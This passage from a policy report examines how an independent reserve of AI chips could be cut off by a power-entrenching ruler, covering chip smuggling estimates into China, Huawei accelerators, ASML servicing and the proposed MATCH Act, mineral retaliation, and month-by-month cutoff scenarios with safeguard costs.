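The best evidence on how well a refusal to sell would keep chips out of a country comes from China, which has bought banned American accelerators on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

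Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One starts with chips leaving legal supply chains. Indictments and news investigations describe diverted or missing chips equal to almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but the true fraction could plausibly be from 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median of 530,000.

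The other method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that buyers imported without a dealer. This gives about 700,000 chips, with even more uncertainty.

Two other groups have made estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

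| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS. Trade statistics offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

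#### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. An indictment made public in March 2026 charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of the company's founders; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, with conspiring to send servers to China without a license. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company claimed to be the final user, but a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

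The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

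#### Whether a reserve could copy this

Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents entered China in 2025, about 3 percent of the compute added worldwide that year. Keeping a reserve at 1 percent of the world's compute would require smuggling a third as much, then increasing that amount about 2.5-fold every year. More powerful chips would make this easier, since fewer boxes would carry the same compute. Buyers would also have to pay more, because smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

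China is a huge market where selling controlled chips is legal. A small host could also legalize the trade, but it might struggle to attract dozens of competing dealers. The supply into China also seems to have depended heavily on a few large operations. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of the compute in the alleged diversions. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers reportedly hold about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips than it imported. The allegation against it is unproven, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. If a few large channels do carry most of the smuggled chips, an entrencher could substantially reduce the flow by closing them.

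The Southeast Asian buyers could also order openly. New license requirements and the location checks in the Chip Security Act would make that harder, but the people who moved the chips did it for money, and an entrencher would still have employees and distributors with the same motive. A refusal would probably keep a reserve from growing as fast as compute in the rest of the world, but enough chips would still get through to replace those that fail and perhaps to expand slowly.

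Buyers who are refused chips may still be able to rent them. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Chinese customers could generally use accelerators in data centers outside China without breaking American rules. A reserve's users could do the same through a friendly company, but they would then depend on a data center owner who could lose its own supply of chips for helping them.

### Chinese accelerators

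China is the only country whose companies design and manufacture advanced accelerators without the US government's permission. Huawei is the largest of these companies. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, against Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, and a seventh of that of Nvidia's B300. With fewer and weaker chips, Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year. An earlier estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was even lower, at 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026 for China as a whole.

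Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't fit transistors as closely together as TSMC, partly because export rules keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei makes up for some of this by using larger chips and connecting thousands of them. Even so, Cottier and Bye (2026) found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

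Smaller Chinese companies are improving too. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) describes benchmark results in which Iluvatar CoreX's Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected measures. That is a good sign for quality, but a reserve would also need a manufacturer to produce thousands of these chips for export.

A chip half as fast as an H100 is good enough for most work that doesn't depend on a race, though it takes more electricity and floor space to do the same work. Supply is the more immediate problem. If Huawei made only Ascend 950s in 2026, its output would equal about 750,000 H100s, and a reserve with 1 percent of the world's compute would need most of it. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Within days,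 Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that Huawei had put its foreign sales on hold. Its next generation is due in 2027, with one model in the first quarter and another in the third, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026).

Engineers would also have to adapt the reserve's programs, because software written for Nvidia's CUDA doesn't run directly on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI has described the Chinese alternatives as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they could get them. The reserve could buy a small Huawei cluster early and move its most important programs over before it had to rely on Huawei's chips.

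Buying from Huawei would give the Chinese government the same power over firmware, parts and new chips that the US government has over Nvidia's customers. That may be acceptable for a reserve meant to resist a US ruler trying to entrench their power, but the Chinese government is not a neutral protector of political freedom in other countries, and it could demand access or influence in return for chips.

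Washington might also punish the buyer of Huawei chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export rules, because the chips were probably designed or made with American technology. An entrencher could use that claim to sanction the host or the reserve's operator. A reserve with separate Nvidia and Huawei clusters could still expand one if either government cut off new chips for the other. But it would need engineers who could run both, and its first Huawei order might prompt the US to refuse to sell it more chips, which is the risk the second supplier was meant to guard against.

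## Shutting down or not servicing the machines that make chips

A compute reserve doesn't need lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, to run the chips it already has, but factories need them to make its future chips. The threat of losing foreign machines, parts and repair crews also makes factories in Taiwan and South Korea obey an American ban on selling to the reserve. The strength of that threat depends on how long a factory can keep running after its toolmakers leave.

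Deliveries of new chips might continue for a few weeks after a factory stopped, while other companies packaged the wafers it had already finished.

### Lithography and ASML

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, shrinking it on the way. The smallest detail it can print in one exposure is roughly

*d* = *k* × *λ* / *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* depends on the factory's skill and is about 0.3 in a good one. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. They can print details of about 43 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers with an *NA* of 0.33 and get down to about 12.

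A factory with only DUV machines can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC makes Huawei's chips this way, but each extra pass takes time and adds errors. TSMC uses EUV for Nvidia's current accelerators.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. It also dominates the market for water-immersion DUV machines, where its one established rival is Nikon of Japan. ASML's EUV machines depend on parts made in Germany and the United States. The German company Trumpf supplies the laser that hits droplets of molten tin to produce the light, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the rest of the light source in San Diego. Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands could therefore each hold up the production of new EUV machines.

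Chip factories also need machines that deposit thin layers of material, etch patterns into them and inspect the results. The largest suppliers include the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

### The reported remote shutdown

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Its sources were anonymous, and two of them said ASML had assured a government of this. Secondhand reports differ on whether it was the US government (heise's *In case China invades Taiwan*) or the Dutch government (Data Center Dynamics). ASML and TSMC declined to comment.

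Nobody has publicly explained how the shutdown would work. Data Center Dynamics reported that ASML was believed to have added a kill switch during routine servicing. heise linked the ability to shut down the machines to the constant maintenance and updates they need. A dedicated switch might stop a machine in minutes, but a machine that only missed its updates might run for weeks or months. It is also unclear whether a shutdown would work on a machine that TSMC had disconnected from the internet, whether TSMC could reverse it, and whether ASML's DUV machines have a similar shutdown mechanism.

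An entrencher in Washington would not automatically control such a switch, because ASML is a Dutch company. The Dutch government would have to agree, or Washington would have to frighten ASML into defying it. TSMC could also disconnect the machines from the network if it saw the order coming, though it would then lose remote support.

The switch could still hurt a reserve if somebody used it for its reported purpose. Disabling TSMC's machines during an invasion would stop Beijing from using them, but it would also cut off the supply of chips to nearly everyone else. According to Data Center Dynamics, the United States was buying 92 percent of its leading-edge chips from TSMC in Taiwan.

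### Engineers, parts and updates

There is much better evidence that the machines depend on ordinary maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate the tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €3.3 billion, more than a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading installed machines.

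Small losses of accuracy matter because an advanced chip goes through about 1,000 manufacturing steps. If each step leaves 99.99 percent of the chips undamaged, about 90 percent survive all 1,000. If the figure falls to 99.9 percent, only 37 percent survive. The factory would then produce less than half as many good chips, even if all its machines were still running.

Estimates of how quickly this would happen are rough. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think advanced tools in China would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months for Chinese factories' yields to degrade without ASML's maintenance, but doesn't identify a source for the figure. Both estimates are predictions, because no large chip factory has completely lost ASML's support. The closest case is a Chinese memory maker that lost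 its American suppliers.

### What happened to YMTC

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory used in solid-state drives. On October 7, 2022, the US government barred American companies and citizens from supporting China's more advanced chip factories. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA pulled their engineers out of YMTC's factory within days. In December the Commerce Department put YMTC on its trade blacklist. The market research firm TrendForce then predicted that YMTC might leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024.

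YMTC laid off about a tenth of its staff, and Apple dropped a plan to put YMTC's memory in iPhones. State-backed investors put in about $7 billion to keep the company growing. Its share of the world market had nearly doubled in the year to mid-2022, to about 5 percent, but by early 2025 it had reached only 8 percent.

The tool ban probably explains part of YMTC's slowdown in those years, though nobody can say how much. The year 2023 was also terrible for memory makers everywhere, and companies with full access to American tools cut production too. Apple's decision had more to do with political pressure in Washington than with the condition of YMTC's machines.

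YMTC's technology kept improving. In late 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights found a YMTC chip with 232 layers of memory cells in a drive on sale in China. YMTC had announced that design before the ban, so the find mainly showed that the company could still manufacture what it had already developed. In early 2025 TechInsights found a 294-layer chip, which is stronger evidence of improvement. Samsung, the market leader, reportedly agreed that year to license some of YMTC's patents.

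YMTC's market share then rose from 8 to 13 percent in a year (TechNode (2026), *YMTC NAND market share climbs to 13% as global competition intensifies*). By August 2026 its revenue share was close to SK Hynix's, and it was making a more advanced mix of chips by layer count (Li (2026), *China memory catch-up broadens*). It now hopes to be the world's largest supplier by the end of 2027 (Wang (2026), *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027*), a company target announced as its parent prepared to sell almost $5 billion of shares.

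YMTC also became a large customer for Chinese toolmakers, which had struggled to win orders from factories that could buy American tools. DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026) reports that 17 companies signed up to invest more than 6 billion yuan (over $800 million) in equipment, materials and components near YMTC's factories. YMTC plans to buy as much as 70 percent of the equipment for its fourth factory in China, well above the share at its existing sites (Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*). But its most advanced memory still depends on foreign tools (Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*), and the remaining 30 percent may be much harder to replace.

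The cutoff therefore seems to have set YMTC back two or three years, after which it had much less effect. A similar cutoff might give a ruler enough time to win a short race, but it would not keep a factory down for a decade.

A cutoff may do more damage to a factory that makes accelerators than it did to YMTC. ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing their machines in China, so YMTC lost only one country's toolmakers. Flash memory is also fairly easy to keep making during a cutoff. Manufacturers improve it by stacking more layers, which depends more on etching deep, narrow holes than on printing fine patterns, and YMTC had no EUV machines that needed servicing.

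On the other hand, YMTC had to replace American tools largely with machines from an immature Chinese industry. If Washington cut off TSMC but the Netherlands and Japan did not, TSMC could still buy from some of the best toolmakers in the world. The worst gaps would probably be in inspection, where KLA has more than half the market, and in EUV light sources.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing advanced Chinese factories. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, shows in detail how a government could try to cut factories off from toolmakers in several countries at once.

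The House draft of March 27 covers machines and components that China and other "countries of concern" can't yet produce in large numbers at a comparable standard. It names all immersion DUV machines, however old or imprecise, and some equipment for etching and depositing materials. Export controls already covered EUV machines. The draft would bar supplies and servicing to any Chinese-owned factory in China that makes advanced chips, and to facilities belonging to SMIC, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and Chinese toolmakers. Foreign companies could keep running advanced factories they already own in China.

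"Servicing" includes repairs, calibration, software and firmware updates, training and remote troubleshooting. The draft also covers the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance," so an ASML engineer could break the rules by giving advice by phone.

The allies would have a short time to fall into line:

1. Within 60 days of the act becoming law, US agencies list the covered machines and factories. American diplomats meanwhile ask the allies to adopt matching bans.
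2. After 150 days, the agencies tell Congress which allies have not done so.
3. The agencies then apply American controls to those countries' machines directly, restrict the use of the American components inside them, or do both.

The government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. It would claim legal authority over foreign machines under the foreign direct product rule and a provision that covers machines with any controlled American content, which in practice means nearly every advanced machine in the world.

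Members of Congress introduced the bill in both chambers in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed it. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). As of December 5, it had not become law. ChinaTalk describes the resulting controls as almost immutable because a president could not lift them alone. Under the March draft, however, they would expire after five years.

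An entrencher could not use this draft against TSMC, because the State Department could add only countries from an existing list of US arms embargoes, and Taiwan is not on it. But the Commerce Department already has wide powers to restrict exports of machines and parts, and a ruler who controlled the department would not need to wait 150 days.

#### Could Chinese engineers maintain the machines alone?

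The servicing ban matters more than the sales ban because China has been stocking up on DUV machines. IO+ reports that YMTC and CXMT already have enough for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would hardly affect them in that time, so the bill's supporters are counting on the existing machines to break down without servicing.

ChinaTalk's main objection is that most of the people who fix these machines in China are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally, often through subcontractors. If the companies left, the factories could offer these engineers higher pay to stay. ASML does send in specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere for some jobs. Losing them would hurt the factories, but the everyday work could continue.

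Replacement parts would be harder to get. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and they come mainly from Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill doesn't make clear whether those companies could still deliver lasers for ASML machines in Chinese factories. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might eventually supply a substitute, and unauthorized suppliers already copy many other parts from leaked designs. China's own etching and deposition tools are close to the standard that advanced chips require, though its companies couldn't quickly make enough of them. Its lithography tools are further behind, and ChinaTalk thinks advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years if the ASML machines failed.

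ChinaTalk's account is convincing about staffing, but it acknowledges that little is known about spare parts. YMTC's recovery supports the optimists on etching and deposition but provides almost no evidence about lasers and lenses. The most likely result is a slow loss of output as factories strip some machines to repair others.

Local staff would help TSMC in the same way. Most of the people who maintain ASML's machines in Taiwan live there, and an entrencher in Washington couldn't order them home. But they would still need spare parts and probably ASML's diagnostic software. EUV machines are also far more complicated than the DUV machines in China, and no unauthorized supplier is known to make EUV mirrors or light sources.

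### Would other governments obey?

The Dutch government has publicly opposed the MATCH Act. Its foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (quoted in Quell). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), and Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

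Money is part of the reason. China provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects it to provide about a fifth in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion. ASML's managers also argue that a ban would push China to develop rival machines faster. They have a financial interest in making this argument, but YMTC's purchases from Chinese toolmakers suggest that a ban would have this effect, though they don't show by how much.

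The Netherlands has usually given way to the United States. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government withheld the license under American pressure. The government restricted exports of some DUV machines in 2023 and revoked a license for several shipments shortly before they were due to leave. Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under export control in July 2023, without naming China. Washington got much of what it wanted, but neither government banned repairs.

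If the MATCH Act passes, Sjoerdsma plans both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Reuters reporting cited by Ma in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. That request would be a weak first response. European countermeasures would be more serious, but the EU has not agreed on any.

Open defiance has worked before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration dropped the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk doubts that the allies would react so strongly now. European governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the profits of particular companies, and the allies have already accepted some American authority over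 chip equipment.

An entrencher would probably meet more resistance than an ordinary president. The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted sales to China partly because they shared the US government's worries about the Chinese military. They would have much less reason to help a ruler cripple Taiwan's largest company to keep chips from the ruler's opponents. But they might still obey out of fear. ASML can't make EUV machines without its San Diego operation, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for much of its defense.

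The dependence runs in both directions, as this table shows:

| Government | What its companies could withhold | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | EUV light sources; etching, deposition and inspection machines | Nobody soon for the light sources; Japanese, Dutch and Chinese companies for many of the rest |
| Netherlands | EUV machines and most immersion DUV machines | Nikon for some DUV; nobody for EUV |
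| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | Nobody soon |
| Japan | Machines that apply light-sensitive chemicals to wafers, and most of the chemicals | A few smaller companies |
| China | Refined rare earths and gallium | Small producers elsewhere |

If Washington cut off TSMC, the Netherlands could stop servicing the ASML machines in Intel's and TSMC's American factories. If nobody got new chips, a ruler who started with 72 times the reserve's compute would still have 72 times as much five years later. With continued growth, the ratio would reach roughly 7,000. A ruler who is already ahead would therefore gain much more by diverting the factories' output than by destroying it.

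If American factories could keep running while Taiwan's couldn't, the ruler's compute would still grow, though more slowly, but the reserve's would stop growing. To protect a reserve, a Dutch government would therefore have to be ready to withdraw ASML's engineers from the United States, a much bolder step than writing to Congress.

### Retaliation through minerals and gases

China's control of rare earths has already forced the United States to drop a restriction on chip technology. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and some car plants in the United States, Europe and Japan soon had to pause production. In May the United States restricted the sale of chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up its export approvals.

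That October, China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. It would have covered many foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for advanced chips and the machines that make them. China suspended the rules the next month as part of a truce with the United States. ASML's machines use rare-earth magnets to position wafers, so a long ban could slow the production of new machines.

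China has already put this pressure on the Netherlands. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. China's commerce ministry has promised "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act becomes law, and the Nexperia dispute gives Dutch ministers good reason to take that seriously.

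An entrencher might tolerate idle car plants, but one who planned to replace soldiers with robots would need rare-earth magnets for their motors. China would therefore keep some influence even over a government that no longer cared about voters. But Beijing would use that influence for its own purposes, and might not risk a trade war to protect someone else's compute reserve.

Other material cutoffs have done less damage. In July 2019 Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in making chips and displays. South Korean chip factories kept running, partly because Samsung could buy some of the chemicals from a Japanese joint venture in Belgium. Before 2022, two Ukrainian companies supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in DUV lasers. Both stopped production after Russia invaded, and prices rose sharply, but chip factories used stored gas until other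 suppliers expanded. Chipmakers need only small amounts of most such materials and will pay almost any price for them.

Helium is harder to stockpile because liquid helium starts to boil away after about six weeks in a shipping container. Factories use it to cool wafers and detect leaks. The United States produces more than 40 percent of the world's helium, and Qatar produces about a third, as a by-product of natural gas. The damage to Qatar's gas plants at Ras Laffan in 2026 therefore disrupted helium production too. South Korea had been getting most of its helium from Qatar.

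A ruler in Washington could exploit such a shortage by holding back American helium exports. Algeria, Russia and Canada also produce helium. Factories can recycle much of the helium they use, but recycling equipment takes months to install.

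## Combined cutoffs: three rulers against three kinds of reserve

An entrencher would probably combine several cutoffs. A ruler in Washington could close cloud accounts, stop firmware updates, ban sales of parts and threaten the host government, all in the same week. The damage would depend on which country the ruler controls and how the reserve's owner has prepared.

Suppose three reserves each have 10,000 Nvidia accelerators in a country outside the ruler's control:

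- The rented reserve is capacity in a data center that an American cloud company runs abroad.
- The connected reserve is a cluster that its owner runs, with an internet connection and Nvidia's support.
- The isolated reserve is an air-gapped cluster with local power, 90 days of diesel and a stock of spare parts.

The ruler controls the United States, China or the Netherlands. The main Dutch chokepoint is ASML's lithography machines. "Serious loss" means the reserve can do less than half its original work for months or longer. The comparison assumes that the chips don't depend on a permission that expires, that nobody bombs the site and, for now, that the host protects it. Nobody has tried any of these cutoffs on a real reserve, so all the times in the table are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

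| Ruler | Reserve | Fastest cutoff | Time to serious loss (inferred) | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rented | Order to close the accounts | Hours to days | The provider obeys before a court intervenes |
| United States | Connected | Harmful firmware update | Days if staff install it; otherwise more than 5 years | Staff stop installing updates in time |
| United States | Isolated | Ban on parts and new chips | More than 5 years | The host keeps protecting the site |
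| China | Rented | Remote shutdown of inverters on the host's grid | More than 5 years, after a brief blackout | The cloud company can buy parts elsewhere |
| China | Connected | Remote shutdown of inverters on the host's grid | More than 5 years, after a brief blackout | Nvidia keeps supplying the owner |
| China | Isolated | Ban on batteries and optical parts | More than 5 years | The site's own batteries and inverters have no hidden radios |
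| Netherlands | Rented | Remote shutdown of chipmaking machines | More than 5 years, or when the rental contract ends | The cloud company doesn't give scarce chips to richer customers |
| Netherlands | Connected | Remote shutdown of chipmaking machines | More than 5 years | Permanent failures stay rare |
| Netherlands | Isolated | Remote shutdown of chipmaking machines | More than 5 years | The stored spares work |

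The figure of "more than 5 years" comes from the wear-out model at a loss rate of 9 percent a year. At the Titan supercomputer's failure rate, it would be about two years.

The table leaves out relative decline, which Washington can impose on a buyer of Nvidia's chips but Beijing can't. The Chinese cutoffs are therefore milder, though Beijing would be the more dangerous ruler if the owner had bought Huawei's accelerators instead.

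### Three cutoffs month by month

These timelines are inferences too. They cover the fastest cutoff, the one where the owner's choices matter most, and one by a small state.

#### The United States against a rented reserve

**Month 0.** The ruler orders the cloud company to drop the customer, and the machines become unavailable within hours. Anthropic's customers got no notice in June 2026, although CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* (2025) had mentioned statements that cloud services would run for at least six months after such an order, which would leave time for diplomacy.

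**Month 1.** The owner has copies of the models and data but needs somewhere to run them. Most of the large alternatives are also American. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries where American operators but not Chinese ones accounted for data center investment, and eight where the reverse was true.

In months 2 to 6, the host's courts might order the cloud company to restore service, or the host might seize the building. Without the company's software, the host's engineers might have only some of the servers running by month 6, or none.

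**In months 7 to 24**, the owner tries to build a replacement. Construction alone could take that long, and the US government would refuse to sell the chips. The owner would probably have to rely on second-hand or smuggled accelerators, and might have only a small fraction of the original capacity after two years.

#### The United States against a connected reserve

In month 0, Nvidia ends support. The chips keep working because the owner's staff hold the passwords and run the control plane. The greatest danger is a signed update that disables the chips, perhaps one that arrived shortly before support ended. If the staff tested earlier updates on a few machines first and now install no new ones, they have probably avoided the only way to shut the chips down quickly.

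**Month 1.** The reserve's bank stops handling its payments for fear of sanctions, the same fear that led Amsterdam Trade Bank's suppliers to cut it off. The site needs another way to pay for electricity, and the simplest is for the host government to pay. The ruler already knows where the chips are from sales records and Nvidia's monitoring software, so the ruler begins threatening the host.

**By month 3,** the frozen software has publicly known flaws. The staff have to choose between fixing what they can themselves and disconnecting the cluster.

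**Months 6 to 24.** Parts fail slowly, while compute elsewhere grows quickly. The last column assumes that the reserve started with 1 percent of the world's compute, that the world total grows 2.5-fold a year and that no chips failed:

| Month | Chips left at 0.45% lost a year | Chips left at 9% lost a year | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 9,989 | 9,767 | 0.80% |
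| 6 | 9,977 | 9,539 | 0.63% |
| 12 | 9,955 | 9,100 | 0.40% |
| 24 | 9,910 | 8,281 | 0.16% |

After two years, the reserve could still run finished models for thousands of users, but it would have lost any contest that depended on matching the ruler's compute.

#### The Netherlands against a connected reserve

**In month 0**, the ruler orders ASML to stop servicing its machines and, if the reported remote shutdown works, to disable them. This does not affect the reserve's existing chips.

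**In months 1 to 3**, deliveries of new chips end once other companies have packaged the finished wafers. The United States and Germany withhold the parts ASML needs, so it soon can't build machines for anyone.

**In months 4 to 12**, foreign governments try to take over ASML's local staff and spare parts. The Dutch dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia suggests this could go badly for the ruler. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from its Chinese owner Wingtech and others, whom it accuses of setting up a competing supply chain in China, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that a court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan ($300 million) of assets in the dispute. In November an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw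 some of its Chinese claims, and Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

If ASML withdrew its engineers but didn't disable the machines, the factories' output might begin to fall seriously between months 12 and 18. That estimate comes from predictions about Chinese factories.

Throughout, the reserve's share of the world's compute hardly changes, because nobody else gets new chips either. A Dutch ruler would therefore do better to use the threat of a cutoff as leverage, for example to demand that Washington or Taipei stop selling to the reserve. Carrying out the threat would end that leverage and ruin the country's most valuable company.

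### How the cutoffs interact

Air-gapping protects a cluster from harmful updates but also cuts it off from security fixes and distant users. Going without those fixes is much more dangerous for a cluster that stays online. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports British government tests in which the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company's network, at about £65 per attempt. In a later test on a simulated 32-step attack, the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded once. A ruler in Washington would have the stronger models and could afford many attempts.

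One compromise is to keep the accelerators off the internet and route users' requests through a few ordinary servers running open-source software, which anyone can patch. This would make the accelerators' old drivers harder to reach, though a determined attacker might still get through.

If the chips need an expiring permission or a location check, isolating them can be enough to stop them. Petrie and colleagues explain that FlexHEG, a proposed system for enforcing rules on chips, would also have an adjustable interval between required updates. A ruler who controlled the rules could shorten a three-month deadline before the break, leaving the owner only days to react.

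Some cutoffs make others worse. Sanctions on the reserve's bank can stop the reserve from buying diesel, which it needs most during a blackout. Repeated blackouts would also wear the chips out faster, so a ban on parts would hurt more.

#### Adding a second supplier

A second supplier helps only if the reserve can work without the first. Either government can eventually stop a cluster that needs both American accelerators and Chinese optical parts. If the owner instead runs separate American and Chinese clusters, each government can stop only the one it supplies.

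Suppose each government has the same probability *p* of cutting off its products, and they decide independently. The chance of losing the whole reserve is 2*p* − *p*² if every machine needs both suppliers, and *p*² if the clusters are separate. With separate clusters, there is still a 2*p*(1 − *p*) chance of losing exactly one. The governments may not decide independently, since the first Huawei order might provoke Washington into cutting off Nvidia's chips.

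*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second chip designer adds little protection if both use the same foundry, packaging line or memory supplier. Nvidia's and Google's accelerators share suppliers in this way. Huawei's are slower but provide more protection, because their new production doesn't depend on TSMC.

### What the safeguards cost

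Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. Scaling down, a 10,000-accelerator reserve would cost $300 million to $500 million and draw about 15 megawatts. The following costs are inferences from these figures, earlier failure rates and current rental prices:

| Safeguard | Amount | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
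| Five years of spare accelerators, at 0.45% lost a year | 250 | $8 million to $13 million |
| Five years of spare accelerators, at 9% lost a year | 4,500 | $135 million to $225 million |
| Diesel for 90 days at full load | 8.8 million liters | $9 million at an assumed $1 a liter, plus tanks |
| Trained staff | Enough to run the site alone | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Keeping the cluster idle | 10,000 accelerators | Up to $287 million a year in lost rent |
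| Buying twice as many chips | 10,000 more | $300 million to $500 million |

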